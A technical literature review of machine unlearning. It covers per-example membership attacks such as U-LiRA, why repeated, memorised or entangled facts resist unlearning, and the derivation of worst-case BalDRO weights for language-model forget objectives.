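Suppose that a forget set has two pictures with these typical scores, each with a standard deviation of 1:

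| | Models that unlearned it | Models that never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Picture 2 | 0 | 4 |

Across both pictures, the forgotten scores and the unseen scores have the same distribution, so a population test that uses only the score does no better than chance. U-LiRA, which tests each picture separately, is right about 98% of the time. For a score of 3, it gives odds of 55 to 1 that picture 1 was in the training data and 55 to 1 that picture 2 was not. Picture 1 is under-forgotten and picture 2 is over-forgotten, and the two errors cancel in the average.

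### 10,240 unlearned image classifiers

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each network they drew 40 forget sets of 200 images from a single class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. After they discarded failed runs, each of the 5,000 images in the class had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

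The population test had an advantage because Hayes and colleagues fitted it to half of the forgotten images on the model under test, whereas they fitted U-LiRA only to other models. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. The two strongest unlearning methods were SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, and SPARSITY, which fine-tunes on the retain set while shrinking many weights towards zero. After either one, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times the population test's. Both methods had therefore removed a good deal of the forgotten images' influence, but much less than the population test suggested.

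The two tests did rank the methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cites this as a reason to use tests that need less compute when the aim is only to compare methods. That seems fair, but a ranking cannot show that the best method is good enough.

Hayes and colleagues also measured the change in each image's exposure, averaged over 100 target models. SCRUB and SPARSITY reduced exposure for most forgotten images. But every method increased it for some, trading their privacy for part of the average gain. SCRUB stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar unseen images, which can happen even when some images are under-forgotten and others over-forgotten.

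Unlearning also made many retained images, which nobody had asked to remove, easier to identify as training data. This happened to more than half of them after SCRUB or SPARSITY, and to nearly 70% after NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term. Fine-tuning on the retain set probably contributes, because it can make the model overfit those images further.

Random variation between runs makes the worst case hard to measure. To test one image, Hayes and colleagues trained 100 networks and applied unlearning to each, varying only the order of the data. U-LiRA's average confidence that the image had been in the training data was above 0.9, but its prediction was wrong for ten of the networks. The most exposed image in a single run may therefore rank highest partly by chance. A worst-case measure of privacy should average over runs, then take the maximum over people.

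### PaLM 2 and the stopping rule that failed

To test language models, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 S on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 that they wrote. Of these 300, 100 were random strings, 100 contained invented private details such as a salary, and 100 gave false or hostile answers. After 15 epochs (passes through the data), the model could reproduce all 300. They then unlearned one group at a time for ten epochs, using either gradient ascent on that group or further training on the retain set.

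U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or more for the private details and the false answers. When the model was trained on the retain set alone, the random strings were well hidden after two epochs, but they became easier to identify from the third. By the tenth, the attack worked as well on them as it had before unlearning, because the model now gave them such low probabilities that they stood out from strings it had never seen. No single stopping time could have suited both kinds of text. The fitted curves are rough because there were only ten shadow models on each side, but the gap is too wide to be explained by this roughness.

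One remedy is to stop unlearning each example at its own time. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the random strings with gradient ascent. For each string, they computed the average log probability it received from models trained without the strings, and they used the string in a training step only while its log probability was above that average. The run ended once more than half of the strings had dropped out. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, because many strings kept losing probability after they dropped out. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give a low probability to any random string.

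This result matters for worst-case objectives because they also control how much each example counts at each step. Even when an example's weight is zero, updates for other examples can still change the model's behavior on it.

### Giving each example its own target

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying difficulty the *missing targets* problem. Gradient ascent should raise the loss on an example only to the value it would have in a retrained model. That value is unknown and differs between examples, and examples reach their values at different times. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that gradient ascent would need a stopping value for each example.

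The right accuracy on the forget set is often not very low. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that if the forget set is a random sample of n training examples, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For 200 examples and a gap of ten percentage points, this bound is under 4%. A retrained classifier should therefore still label most such images correctly, and an unlearning method that makes a model mislabel them has over-forgotten.

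The failed stopping rule did have a target for every string, but it could only push a string down or leave it alone. Georgiev and colleagues instead minimise the squared difference

(model's output on x − retrained model's output on x)²

over the forget set and a sample of the retain set. An example that overshoots gets pulled back. In their image experiments, examples generally stayed forgotten once they had reached their targets, and the training used less than 5% of the compute of a full retraining.

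This assumes that the retrained model's outputs are available, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining. The practical version predicts those outputs by starting from the original model's output on x and subtracting an estimate of how much each forgotten example contributed to it. It came close to retraining, although some deviation remained in the tail of the retained and unseen images. Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models to estimate the contributions, though they also report an approximation that needs less compute and gives somewhat worse results. When they counted only each example's effect on itself, the predictions stayed accurate for random forget sets but got worse for sets of related images, especially in the tail.

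Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, apply a similar idea with a method called SALA. It measures how many standard deviations an example's score lies from its target and adds the average squared distance to an existing method's objective. Training stops when a set share of examples, for instance 95%, lies close enough to their targets. SALA can be added to SalUn, which updates the weights most relevant to the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

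| | Accuracy on the forget set | Similarity to retraining, by averages | Accuracy of a per-example attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 93.7% | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| SalUn | 95.3% | 0.95 | 92.4% |
| SalUn with SALA | 95.6% | 0.97 | 52.2% |
| SalUn with SALA, cheaper targets | 95.1% | 0.98 | 56.0% |

Accuracy on the forget set is almost the same in the second and third rows, but the attack goes from nearly always right to barely better than guessing. Computing the targets in full takes dozens of training runs. The lower-compute version takes one run, which trains two branches on opposite halves of the data so that each example is new to one of them.

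Both remedies keep an average objective and change the loss inside it. SALA also borrows from the worst-case approach by allowing extra weight on examples that are hard to forget and by requiring its stopping condition to hold for that group separately. But the two papers mainly provide evidence for better targets, and only weak evidence for giving the hardest examples more weight.

The improvement was much smaller on text. When GPT-2 unlearned passages of Wikipedia, the attack was right 58.4% of the time after SalUn, 51.9% after plain gradient ascent and 50.9% after SALA. There was probably little memorisation to detect, since a retrained GPT-2 predicted its own training text only slightly better than the forgotten passages. PaLM 2, by contrast, had memorised its 300 strings.

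### The most exposed examples

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that U-LiRA as first used still understates the problem, because it draws its forgotten examples at random and most training examples are safe anyway. They picked out 600 CIFAR-10 images that the original models had memorised strongly and 600 that they had barely memorised. They then unlearned the memorised images either alone or together with the others. The attack's accuracy on the memorised images was:

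| Method | Unlearned alone | Unlearned with the other 600 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARSITY | 50.5% | 53.4% |
| SCRUB | 54.5% | 68.3% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 70.3% | 72.4% |

Naderloui and colleagues suspect that this happens because each training step averages the gradients of a mixed batch, so the easy images weaken the update that the memorised ones need. A worst-case objective is meant to correct this, which makes the table the most direct support for such an objective in the privacy literature covered here. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the mixed forget set was twice as large, the settings were tuned separately for each set, and only SCRUB shows a big difference.

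The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of attack. Against SCRUB, Naderloui and colleagues' version of U-LiRA was right 53.8% of the time on random images from one class and 62.8% of the time on memorised images unlearned in a mixed set. Their new attack, RULI, was right 65.5% of the time on those memorised images.

Unlearning also reduced accuracy on unusual images in the retain set. The networks still classified between 94% and 98% of all retained CIFAR-10 images correctly, but their accuracy on the strongly memorised ones averaged 65%, compared with 96% for a retrained network. An average retain loss hides this damage, just as an average forget loss hides surviving knowledge. If a worst-case forget term pushes harder on unusual images, it could well lower accuracy on unusual retained images too.

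Some of the harm to retained examples comes from removal itself. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) deleted the 5,000 most exposed CIFAR-10 images and retrained from scratch. Before the deletion, their attack identified 1.5% of the training images at a very low false-alarm rate. That figure would have fallen to 0.1% if the remaining images had stayed as safe as before, but it fell only to 0.6%, because other images became outliers once the most extreme ones were gone. Removing the most exposed examples can therefore make others more exposed, even with perfect unlearning.

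Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report something similar for a population attack. After retraining without the forget set, the share of retained CIFAR-10 images that the attack labelled as training data rose from 80% to 91%. This rise alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that labelled more images of every kind as training data would also score higher. Fu and colleagues' main attack compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning, and identified retained examples better than attacks on either model alone. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also finds that access to both versions exposes retained data.

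U-LiRA is still a common benchmark, and *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes it as the strongest per-example attack on unlearning. But Georgiev and colleagues point out that a model reduced to random guessing would pass the test, because it treats forgotten and unseen images alike. Hayes and colleagues also show that a normal curve can fit the scores badly. In an artificial case with two-peaked scores, U-LiRA was right 58% of the time with a normal curve and nearly 80% with a more flexible one.

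Its headline accuracy is also an average over examples, even though each example gets its own test. Georgiev and colleagues and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues instead report the 95th percentile of the distance from retrained models. This is a value at risk, so it doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% are.

### From private records to weapons knowledge

Privacy gives the clearest argument for a worst-case measure. Under Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation, each person has their own "right to be forgotten". If unlearning makes 190 people safer and ten people more exposed, the ten still have a valid complaint, even though the others benefited.

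No individual has a comparable claim that a model should forget a particular fact about pathogens. The harm from weapons knowledge falls on the public, so the argument for a worst-case objective depends on how attacks work rather than on fairness between examples.

Privacy also has a different target, since it requires a match with a retrained model. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) notes that a loss can reveal membership by being too high as well as too low. In the ten-question example, suppose retrained models are at about 0.15 on every answer, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. Model B matches them, while model A's surviving answer is 3.9 standard deviations too high and its other nine are 2.2 too low. If the loss is the squared distance from the target, A has a mean of 5.7 and a maximum of 15.5, and B has zero for both, so B is now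 better on either measure.

For weapons knowledge, the nine very low probabilities do no harm in themselves. A suitable loss would count only the amount by which an answer's probability exceeds a baseline, such as the probability from a model trained on filtered data. With a baseline of 0.15, A's mean excess is 0.075 and B's is zero, so B now does better even on the mean, because A gets no credit for pushing nine answers below the baseline. If B instead gave every answer a probability of 0.25, its mean excess would be 0.10 and A would do better on the mean, but B would still do better on the maximum, with an excess of 0.10 against A's 0.75. A good baseline therefore removes only some of the disagreement between the two objectives.

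Membership inference is the wrong test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker gains little from knowing that a virology paper was in the training data. A model could also pass the test and still answer every dangerous question, if a model retrained without the forgotten data would answer them too. Even for private data in language models, *PrivUn* (2026) rejects membership as the standard and measures whether the model can still produce the private details. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that benchmarks such as TOFU and WMDP test forgetting only on a fixed set of questions, so passing them is limited evidence that the information can't be extracted in other ways.

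The findings about training probably carry over better, because they do not depend on why someone wants the data removed. A developer who stops unlearning when average WMDP accuracy reaches 25% uses the same kind of rule as SCRUB, and should expect some answers to be under-forgotten and others over-forgotten. The evidence is still limited for removing hazardous knowledge, since it comes mostly from image classifiers, small language models and 300 planted strings, whereas a fact about pathogens may appear in thousands of documents. Naderloui and colleagues doubt that per-example membership tests are practical for large language models. Testing for hazards question by question should take much less compute, because it requires no shadow models for each example, and a single model trained on filtered data could supply a rough baseline for every question.

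## Why some facts are harder to unlearn than others

A worst-case objective can do better than an average one only if some examples are harder to unlearn than others. If the model unlearned every example at the same rate, the mean and the maximum would fall together, so it would not matter which one the training minimised. Difficulty does vary, but whether it is worthwhile to put extra weight on a hard example depends on why it is hard. The training data may have repeated the fact thousands of times, the model may have stored it as an exception, or the fact may share much of its internal processing with knowledge the developer wants to keep.

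### Biographies repeated ten times

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested the effect of repetition by training small language models from scratch so that they could control how often each fact appeared. They invented 10,000 people and used templates to write a six-sentence biography of each, covering details such as birthday, university and employer. Biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, worded differently each time. The models also saw questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them to answer questions. By the end of training, they completed nearly all the biographies correctly and answered about 80% of the questions they had not seen. Accuracy on both tasks was similar for the repeated and unrepeated people, so it did not show, before unlearning, which group would be harder to remove.

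Krishnan and colleagues then made the model unlearn one detail, such as the employer, for one group at a time, training only on the questions. With gradient ascent on a model of 20 million parameters, accuracy on those questions fell well below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a sentence from the biography, its accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the repeated people than for the others. The same gap appeared in models of 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, and with SimNPO, a relative of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. Larger models kept more of the biographies while appearing to forget the answers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know", showed no gap because it removed almost nothing. Accuracy on biography completion never fell below 98% for either group.

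A worst-case objective computed on the questions would not have detected this gap, because both groups looked forgotten on those questions. It would have put extra weight on the repeated people only if the loss had also covered biography completion. The experiment also doesn't show that easy examples impede the unlearning of hard ones, because the two groups were never in the same forget set.

The people who appeared repeatedly were also described in different wordings. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that facts learned through paraphrases are easier to unlearn, and that a single fact is hard to remove from a longer passage. If paraphrasing made unlearning easier here too, the 20-point gap understates the effect of repetition alone.

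For a test on real knowledge, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. They counted how often the subject of a question appeared within 200 tokens of its answer, and compared rare facts with frequent ones:

| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
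| Mixed Wikipedia questions | 226 | 185,913 |

Unlearning went further on the rare facts than on the frequent ones in all three datasets, for a similar loss of general ability. In some runs the model stopped giving the right answers to reworded questions about frequent facts, but its score on true-or-false versions of those questions never fell below 99%. How often these facts appear was not randomised, and Beijing is connected to far more of a model's other knowledge than Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba. The invented biographies are therefore better evidence that repetition itself makes a fact harder to unlearn.

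### Exceptions the model had to memorise

In image classifiers, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied how much a model's prediction on an example depends on having trained on it. The memorisation score of an example is

P(correct label, if trained on it) − P(correct label, if trained without it)

A typical photograph of a dog might get the right label 99% of the time either way, for a score of zero. An odd one might go from 20% to 95%, for a score of 0.75. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, middling or high scores, and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one:

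(1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the two models on that set, so a perfect match scores 1.

Most methods matched a model retrained without the forgotten images less closely as memorisation of those images rose. The least memorised images needed no unlearning, because the original model already treated them much as a retrained model would. Methods that train the model to give forgotten images wrong labels, such as SalUn, showed the opposite pattern, because they made the model mislabel the least memorised images, which a retrained model gets right.

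Zhao and colleagues' remedy, called RUM, splits the forget set into subsets with similar memorisation scores and unlearns them one after another. A subset stays in the retain set until its turn comes. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images from each level of memorisation, the match with retraining was:

| Method | All at once | Three random subsets | Three subsets by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
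| L1-sparse (fine-tuning that also shrinks weights towards zero) | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Splitting the images at random made the results worse, so the gain comes from grouping similar images. The gain is less certain for NegGrad+, where the confidence intervals overlap. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised third alone, fine-tuning for the middle third and using SalUn on the most memorised third. Reweighting can reproduce part of this by giving the least memorised third a weight of zero, but it cannot use a different method for each group.

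For weapons knowledge, leaving the least memorised examples alone could be the worst choice, because a model would learn those facts from other documents anyway.

### The forget set that retraining could not erase

*Challenging Forgets* shows how far this can go. Its two-level search for the hardest forget set gives every training image a weight w, which is 1 if the image is in the forget set and 0 if it is not. The lower level unlearns the current forget set by lowering the ordinary training loss on the retained images and raising it on the others. The upper level then changes the weights, with the size of the forget set fixed, to minimise

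sum of w × (unlearned model's training loss on the image)

A low value means that the unlearned model still recognises the images it was meant to forget. In principle, the upper level requires calculating how the unlearned model would change with every weight, which takes a lot of computation. The search avoids this by using only the sign of each gradient in the lower level. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips a sign, so this dependence can be treated as zero.

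The search for the images hardest to erase selected a tenth of CIFAR-10, and a model retrained without those images labelled all of them correctly. Models retrained without a random tenth mislabelled 5.3% of the images removed. A membership attack classed all of the selected images as training data, although the retrained model had not been trained on them. Training on the other nine tenths gave about the same test accuracy as training on subsets chosen by methods designed to find the most useful data. The hardest images to erase were therefore redundant ones, whose content the model could learn just as well from the rest.

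Some unlearning methods appeared to succeed where retraining had failed. After SalUn, a relabelling method, the attack classified 96% of the selected images as never seen, compared with 0% after retraining. *Challenging Forgets* calls this a false sense of effectiveness. Redundant knowledge can be suppressed, but here suppressing it also damaged what the model was supposed to keep. Boundary shrinking, another relabelling method, cut test accuracy to 72%, compared with 95% for the retrained model.

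The two 2024 papers seem to disagree about which images are hard to unlearn because they measure difficulty differently. Zhao and colleagues measure how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one, and this distance is greatest for exceptions. *Challenging Forgets* measures how much the model can still do after unlearning, which is greatest for common cases. *LoReUn* (2025) likewise found that existing methods did worse on CIFAR-10 images with the lowest original loss, whereas Zhao and colleagues found low-confidence images harder. For dangerous capabilities, remaining ability is the more relevant measure, and by that measure the redundant images resemble Krishnan and colleagues' frequent facts.

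### Predicting difficulty before unlearning

If developers could tell in advance which facts will survive, they could assign weights before training. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to predict this from *circuits*, the connections between a model's components that contribute most to a given answer. They run the two-level search in both directions to find a group of easy examples and a group of hard ones, and extract a reference circuit for each group. Any other example then gets the score

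(1 − similarity to easy) / [(1 − similarity to easy) + (1 − similarity to hard)]

An example with a similarity of 0.6 to the easy circuit and 0.8 to the hard one scores 0.67, on the hard side of the scale.

On TOFU, the choice of forget set strongly affected how well unlearning worked. Averaged over four unlearning methods, the measure of successful forgetting was 57.8 for the standard set, 61.1 for an easy set chosen by the score, and 43.7 for a hard one. Unlearning the hard set also reduced performance on retained questions by 2.4 points more than unlearning the standard set did. The easy examples relied on a small group of shared connections in the early and middle layers, while the hard ones used more varied connections, often close to the output. Length did not explain the difference, since it barely correlated with the score.

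The score is still a doubtful basis for weighting examples. Finding the reference circuits takes several unlearning runs, so the prediction is only partly made in advance. The score also disagrees with an earlier measure from *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), which treats a sample as hard if small changes to the model's parameters barely affect its probability. On TOFU the correlation between the two scores is −0.27, so examples that rank as hard on one tend slightly to rank as easy on the other. The earlier paper found that frequent and strongly connected samples are harder to unlearn. It also found that moving from easy samples to hard ones sped up training, whereas a worst-case objective would start with the hard ones.

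Difficulty can also depend on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, examined facts about Harry Potter and US senators. Before unlearning, models recalled a fact more often when the prompt named people or things with many links to others in the same subject (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after the model was trained to give generic replies. It was negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs. Shah and colleagues suggest that connected facts share parameters with other facts in the forget set, so each step against one also weakens the rest. If each fact's weight in the objective is fixed in advance for one method, the weights could therefore favour the wrong facts under another. DRO avoids this problem because it recomputes the weights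 from the current losses.

### What it costs to move the weights

Putting more weight on a hard fact does not make it easier to remove. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, prove a lower bound on the damage to retained knowledge. Let γ be the amount by which unlearning must lower the model's score on the target knowledge, and let d be the distance that the model's weights move. The proof makes three assumptions about the region around the original model:

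- The target score changes by at most K × d.
- The retained score has a gradient of length at most ε at the starting point, so it can initially improve by at most ε per unit of movement.
- A movement of d in any direction leaves the retained score at least μd²/2 below what that gradient predicts, for some positive μ.

The first assumption means that the weights must move at least γ/K. By the other two, a movement of d costs at least μd²/2 − εd in retained score. If ε is less than μγ/(2K), the loss is therefore at least

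μγ²/(2K²) − εγ/K

which is greater than zero.

Chew and colleagues prove this for one target score, but the argument also applies to each fact in a forget set. Suppose every fact must fall by 0.8, K is 4 for nine ordinary facts and 1 for an entrenched one, and ε is zero. The ordinary facts require a movement of at least 0.2 and the entrenched fact requires at least 0.8, so its minimum damage is 16 times as great. Because the same weights must satisfy every threshold, the most entrenched fact sets the minimum damage for the whole set. An average objective can leave that fact in place and avoid the extra damage, whereas a strict worst-case objective requires removing the fact despite the damage.

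The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is strong. Together with the second, it implies that a large enough change to the weights in any direction harms retained knowledge. But a model with billions of weights can probably change in many directions with little effect on what it should keep, and a good unlearning method would search for those directions. The bound makes precise the argument that unlearning harms retained knowledge, but it does not establish that this harm is unavoidable in real models.

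Chew and colleagues tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, but the proof does not depend on images. In two such models, NPO removed knowledge added by fine-tuning much faster than knowledge from the original training. This difference is consistent with the theory, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the added knowledge and leaves the model no worse than it was then. Results on TOFU, where models learn about invented authors through fine-tuning, may therefore make weapons knowledge look easier to remove than it is.

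### When extra weight is likely to help

When facts are hard to unlearn because they are frequent, extra weight goes to the knowledge that remains, provided that the loss can detect it. *FaLW* (2026) found that when some classes dominate the forget set, unlearning methods typically under-forget the common classes and over-forget the rare ones, even though an average already gives the common classes most of the total weight. *FaLW* therefore adjusts each example's weight according to how far it is from being properly forgotten. The same approach could help with frequent dangerous facts, but the drawbacks are likely to be large, and facts that also appear in standard textbooks may not be worth removing.

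Extra weight looks most promising for facts the model memorised as exceptions. Little else in the training data supports them, so they should be easier to remove without affecting other knowledge. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* cites work by Baluta and colleagues in which unusual data needed more gradient ascent but gave better unlearning, while unlearning typical data was faster but badly damaged the model's general ability. A hazardous laboratory detail in only one or two papers would probably behave like the unusual data. But some exceptions are mislabelled examples, and extra weight on those is wasted.

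Putting extra weight on an exception also runs into the missing-targets problem, and sometimes the model no longer contains the information needed to find the right target. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a learner that stores only the smallest positive example and uses it as the threshold. Two datasets can share that example but differ in the next smallest. If the shared example is deleted, retraining would give a different threshold for each dataset, but the correct one can't be determined from the model and the forget set alone.

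When a fact is entangled with benign knowledge, giving it extra weight in the unlearning objective is likely to do harm. Zhao and colleagues measured entanglement by how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's internal representations, and every method they tested did worse when the overlap was high. However, they varied the overlap by choosing different forget sets, so the images also changed and may have affected the results.

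Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using the method from *Beyond Data Filtering* to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much retained knowledge as the best-separated ones under RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent. Under another method the ratio was 1.3, within the margin of error. The weighted gradient ascent emphasizes the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, much as a worst-case objective would, but the most entangled model still lost more retained knowledge.

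For entangled facts, it is better to put the extra weight on the retain set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set were damaged most, and its method samples those examples more often during training. This protects only what the developer has included in the retain set. The retain set for Wybitul and colleagues' models contained no medicine, chemistry or earth science, and removing biology damaged knowledge of those subjects more than knowledge of distant ones.

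## The BalDRO method for language models

BalDRO is the most direct test so far of a worst-case forget objective on language models. Shao and colleagues started from NPO and tracked the perplexity of each answer in the forget set, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely. Answers that started with similar perplexity soon diverged and levelled off at different epochs, so a run long enough to remove the hardest answers over-forgets the easy ones. BalDRO gives the harder answers more weight, and it doesn't need a record of how often each fact appeared in the training data. In most comparisons it scores better than the same method without the weights, but the scores provide little evidence about whether the least-forgotten answers are gone.

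### Deriving the weights

BalDRO keeps the retain loss unchanged and replaces the average forget loss with a two-level problem. The inner problem is to find the weighting that makes the forget loss as large as possible, within a KL divergence of η from equal weights. The outer problem is to find the model that minimises this weighted loss. Shao and colleagues call this a min-sup process, where "sup" is short for supremum, the largest value.

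The inner level has an exact solution. For an example with forget loss ℓ, let q be its weight divided by its equal share. The values of q average 1, and the KL divergence from equal weights is the mean of q log q, so the problem is

maximise mean(qℓ), subject to mean(q log q) ≤ η and mean(q) = 1

Lagrange's method turns each constraint into a term of the objective. With a price of β per unit of divergence and a multiplier m for the second constraint, the quantity to maximise is

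mean(qℓ) − β[mean(q log q) − η] + m[mean(q) − 1]

At the maximum, a tiny change in any single q makes no difference, which gives one equation per example:

ℓ − β(1 + log q) + m = 0

Hence q is exp(ℓ/β) times exp(m/β − 1). The second factor is the same for every example, and the requirement that q averages 1 determines it:

q = exp(ℓ/β) / mean of exp(ℓ/β)

With this q, the quantity ℓ − β log q has the same value for every example, namely

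β log(mean of exp(ℓ/β))

The inner maximum is this value plus βη, a constant that training can ignore.

For large β, the objective is close to the mean loss plus the variance of the losses divided by 2β, so it mildly penalizes uneven forgetting. As β shrinks, the objective approaches the maximum loss, and for n examples it is never more than β log n below that maximum. With β = 2 and 32 examples, this bound is 6.9, so the objective is close to the maximum only if the losses differ by much more than 6.9.

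In the original problem, the radius η is fixed and β follows from it. Shao and colleagues fix β instead because this makes training simpler and more stable. Late in training, when the losses hardly differ, an adversary with a fixed radius would still shift the weights as far as the radius allows, whereas with a fixed β the weights become nearly equal again. The second behaviour is probably better for unlearning, since small differences between forgotten answers don't matter.

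### BalDRO-G and BalDRO-DV

BalDRO-G takes its name from group DRO but uses no predefined groups. At each step it sorts the mini-batch (the few examples that the model trains on together) by forget loss, keeps the half with the highest losses and averages them. This is CVaR at 50% within each batch. Each example in the harder half gets twice the weight it would have in an ordinary average over the batch, and the rest get none. Shao and colleagues also tried keeping 25%, 75% or all of the batch, and 50% worked best.

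The cutoff is less precise when applied within batches. In a large forget set, an example that is easier than 60% of the others should get no weight under CVaR at 50%. In a random batch of 8, that example is still in the harder half about 29% of the time, and in a batch of 32, about 13% of the time.

BalDRO-DV uses the smooth formula, and the DV stands for Donsker and Varadhan, the mathematicians who developed that form of the KL problem. It also works within each batch, where the weights sum to one. In a batch of 8, no example can therefore get more than eight times its equal share, however small β is. An adversary free to weight a whole forget set of 200 could give one example 200 times its share. So neither version comes near a pure maximum over the forget set, which would likely be too unstable to train on.

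Both versions add very little computation, since a sort or a few exponentials are negligible compared with a pass through a language model. Shao and colleagues also tried DRO on the retain loss, but the results got worse on both of their benchmarks. They conclude that the imbalance lies mainly in the forget set. However, their utility scores are averages, so damage to a few unusual retained facts might not show up in them.

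### How the weights interact with the forget loss

BalDRO is added to an existing forget loss, and the choice of that loss matters a great deal. Gradient ascent uses log p as the loss ℓ, so the weight exp(ℓ/β) is p^(1/β), and an answer loses weight as its probability falls. In the ten-question example, model A has nine answers at 0.02 and one at 0.90. At β = 1, lowering a forgotten answer from 0.02 to one in ten billion reduces the objective by about 0.02, while lowering the surviving answer to 0.02 reduces it by 1.7. The useful change therefore counts about 90 times as much as the useless one, which corrects a fault of the plain average, where the useless change counted five times as much.

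BalDRO does not fix the other fault of gradient ascent, which is that the objective has no lower bound. Because the weights always sum to one, BalDRO can shift the pressure between answers but cannot reduce the total. Once all ten answers have a probability of one in ten billion, each gets a tenth of the weight, and gradient ascent keeps pushing their probabilities down at full strength. The model can still drift until it writes gibberish. Shao and colleagues list gradient ascent among their baselines but report no run that adds BalDRO to it.

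NPO does have a lower bound. With its loss, BalDRO-DV's weights are proportional to

(1 + (p/p₀)^γ)^(2/(γβ))

and this multiplies the factor that NPO already applies, so a forgotten answer loses pressure twice over. The table gives the push on model A's surviving answer in the linear classifier, divided by the push on one of its nine forgotten answers. It assumes that every answer started at 0.90.

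| Forget loss | Without BalDRO | BalDRO-DV, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| NPO, γ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| NPO, γ = 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

BalDRO-DV helps in each case, but with NPO at γ = 0.1, the surviving answer still gets a weaker push than each forgotten one. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses that value of γ, citing earlier work. A smaller β would concentrate the weight further.

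NPO also affects which answers count as the worst forgotten. Its loss depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, so every answer starts with the same loss, even those the model hardly knew. Suppose one answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and another's from 0.05 to 0.04. With γ and β both at 1, BalDRO-DV gives the second answer 1.8 times the weight of the first, although the model is over seven times more likely to produce the first. Someone worried about weapons knowledge would want the first answer to have more weight.

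SimNPO ranks the two answers the other way, because it makes no comparison with the original model. It also corrects for length:

(2/γ) log(1 + p^(γ/length))

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduced SimNPO to fix what it calls a reference model bias in NPO, and reports better results than NPO on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. SimNPO's loss cannot fall below zero, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that nothing in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point, and finds that general ability suffers badly even with a retain term.

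SatImp, the third method that Shao and colleagues combine with BalDRO, fits it poorly. SatImp multiplies each token's log probability by p^a(1 − p)^b, where p is the token's probability and a and b are positive settings. As they write the formula, the resulting loss does not measure how much the model still knows. With both settings at 1, a token with probability 0.9 has a loss of −0.009, one with probability 0.25 has −0.26, and one with probability 0.0001 has −0.0009. BalDRO would therefore treat an answer made up of thoroughly forgotten tokens as slightly less forgotten than one the model still knows, and give it slightly more weight.

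### TOFU and its forget quality score

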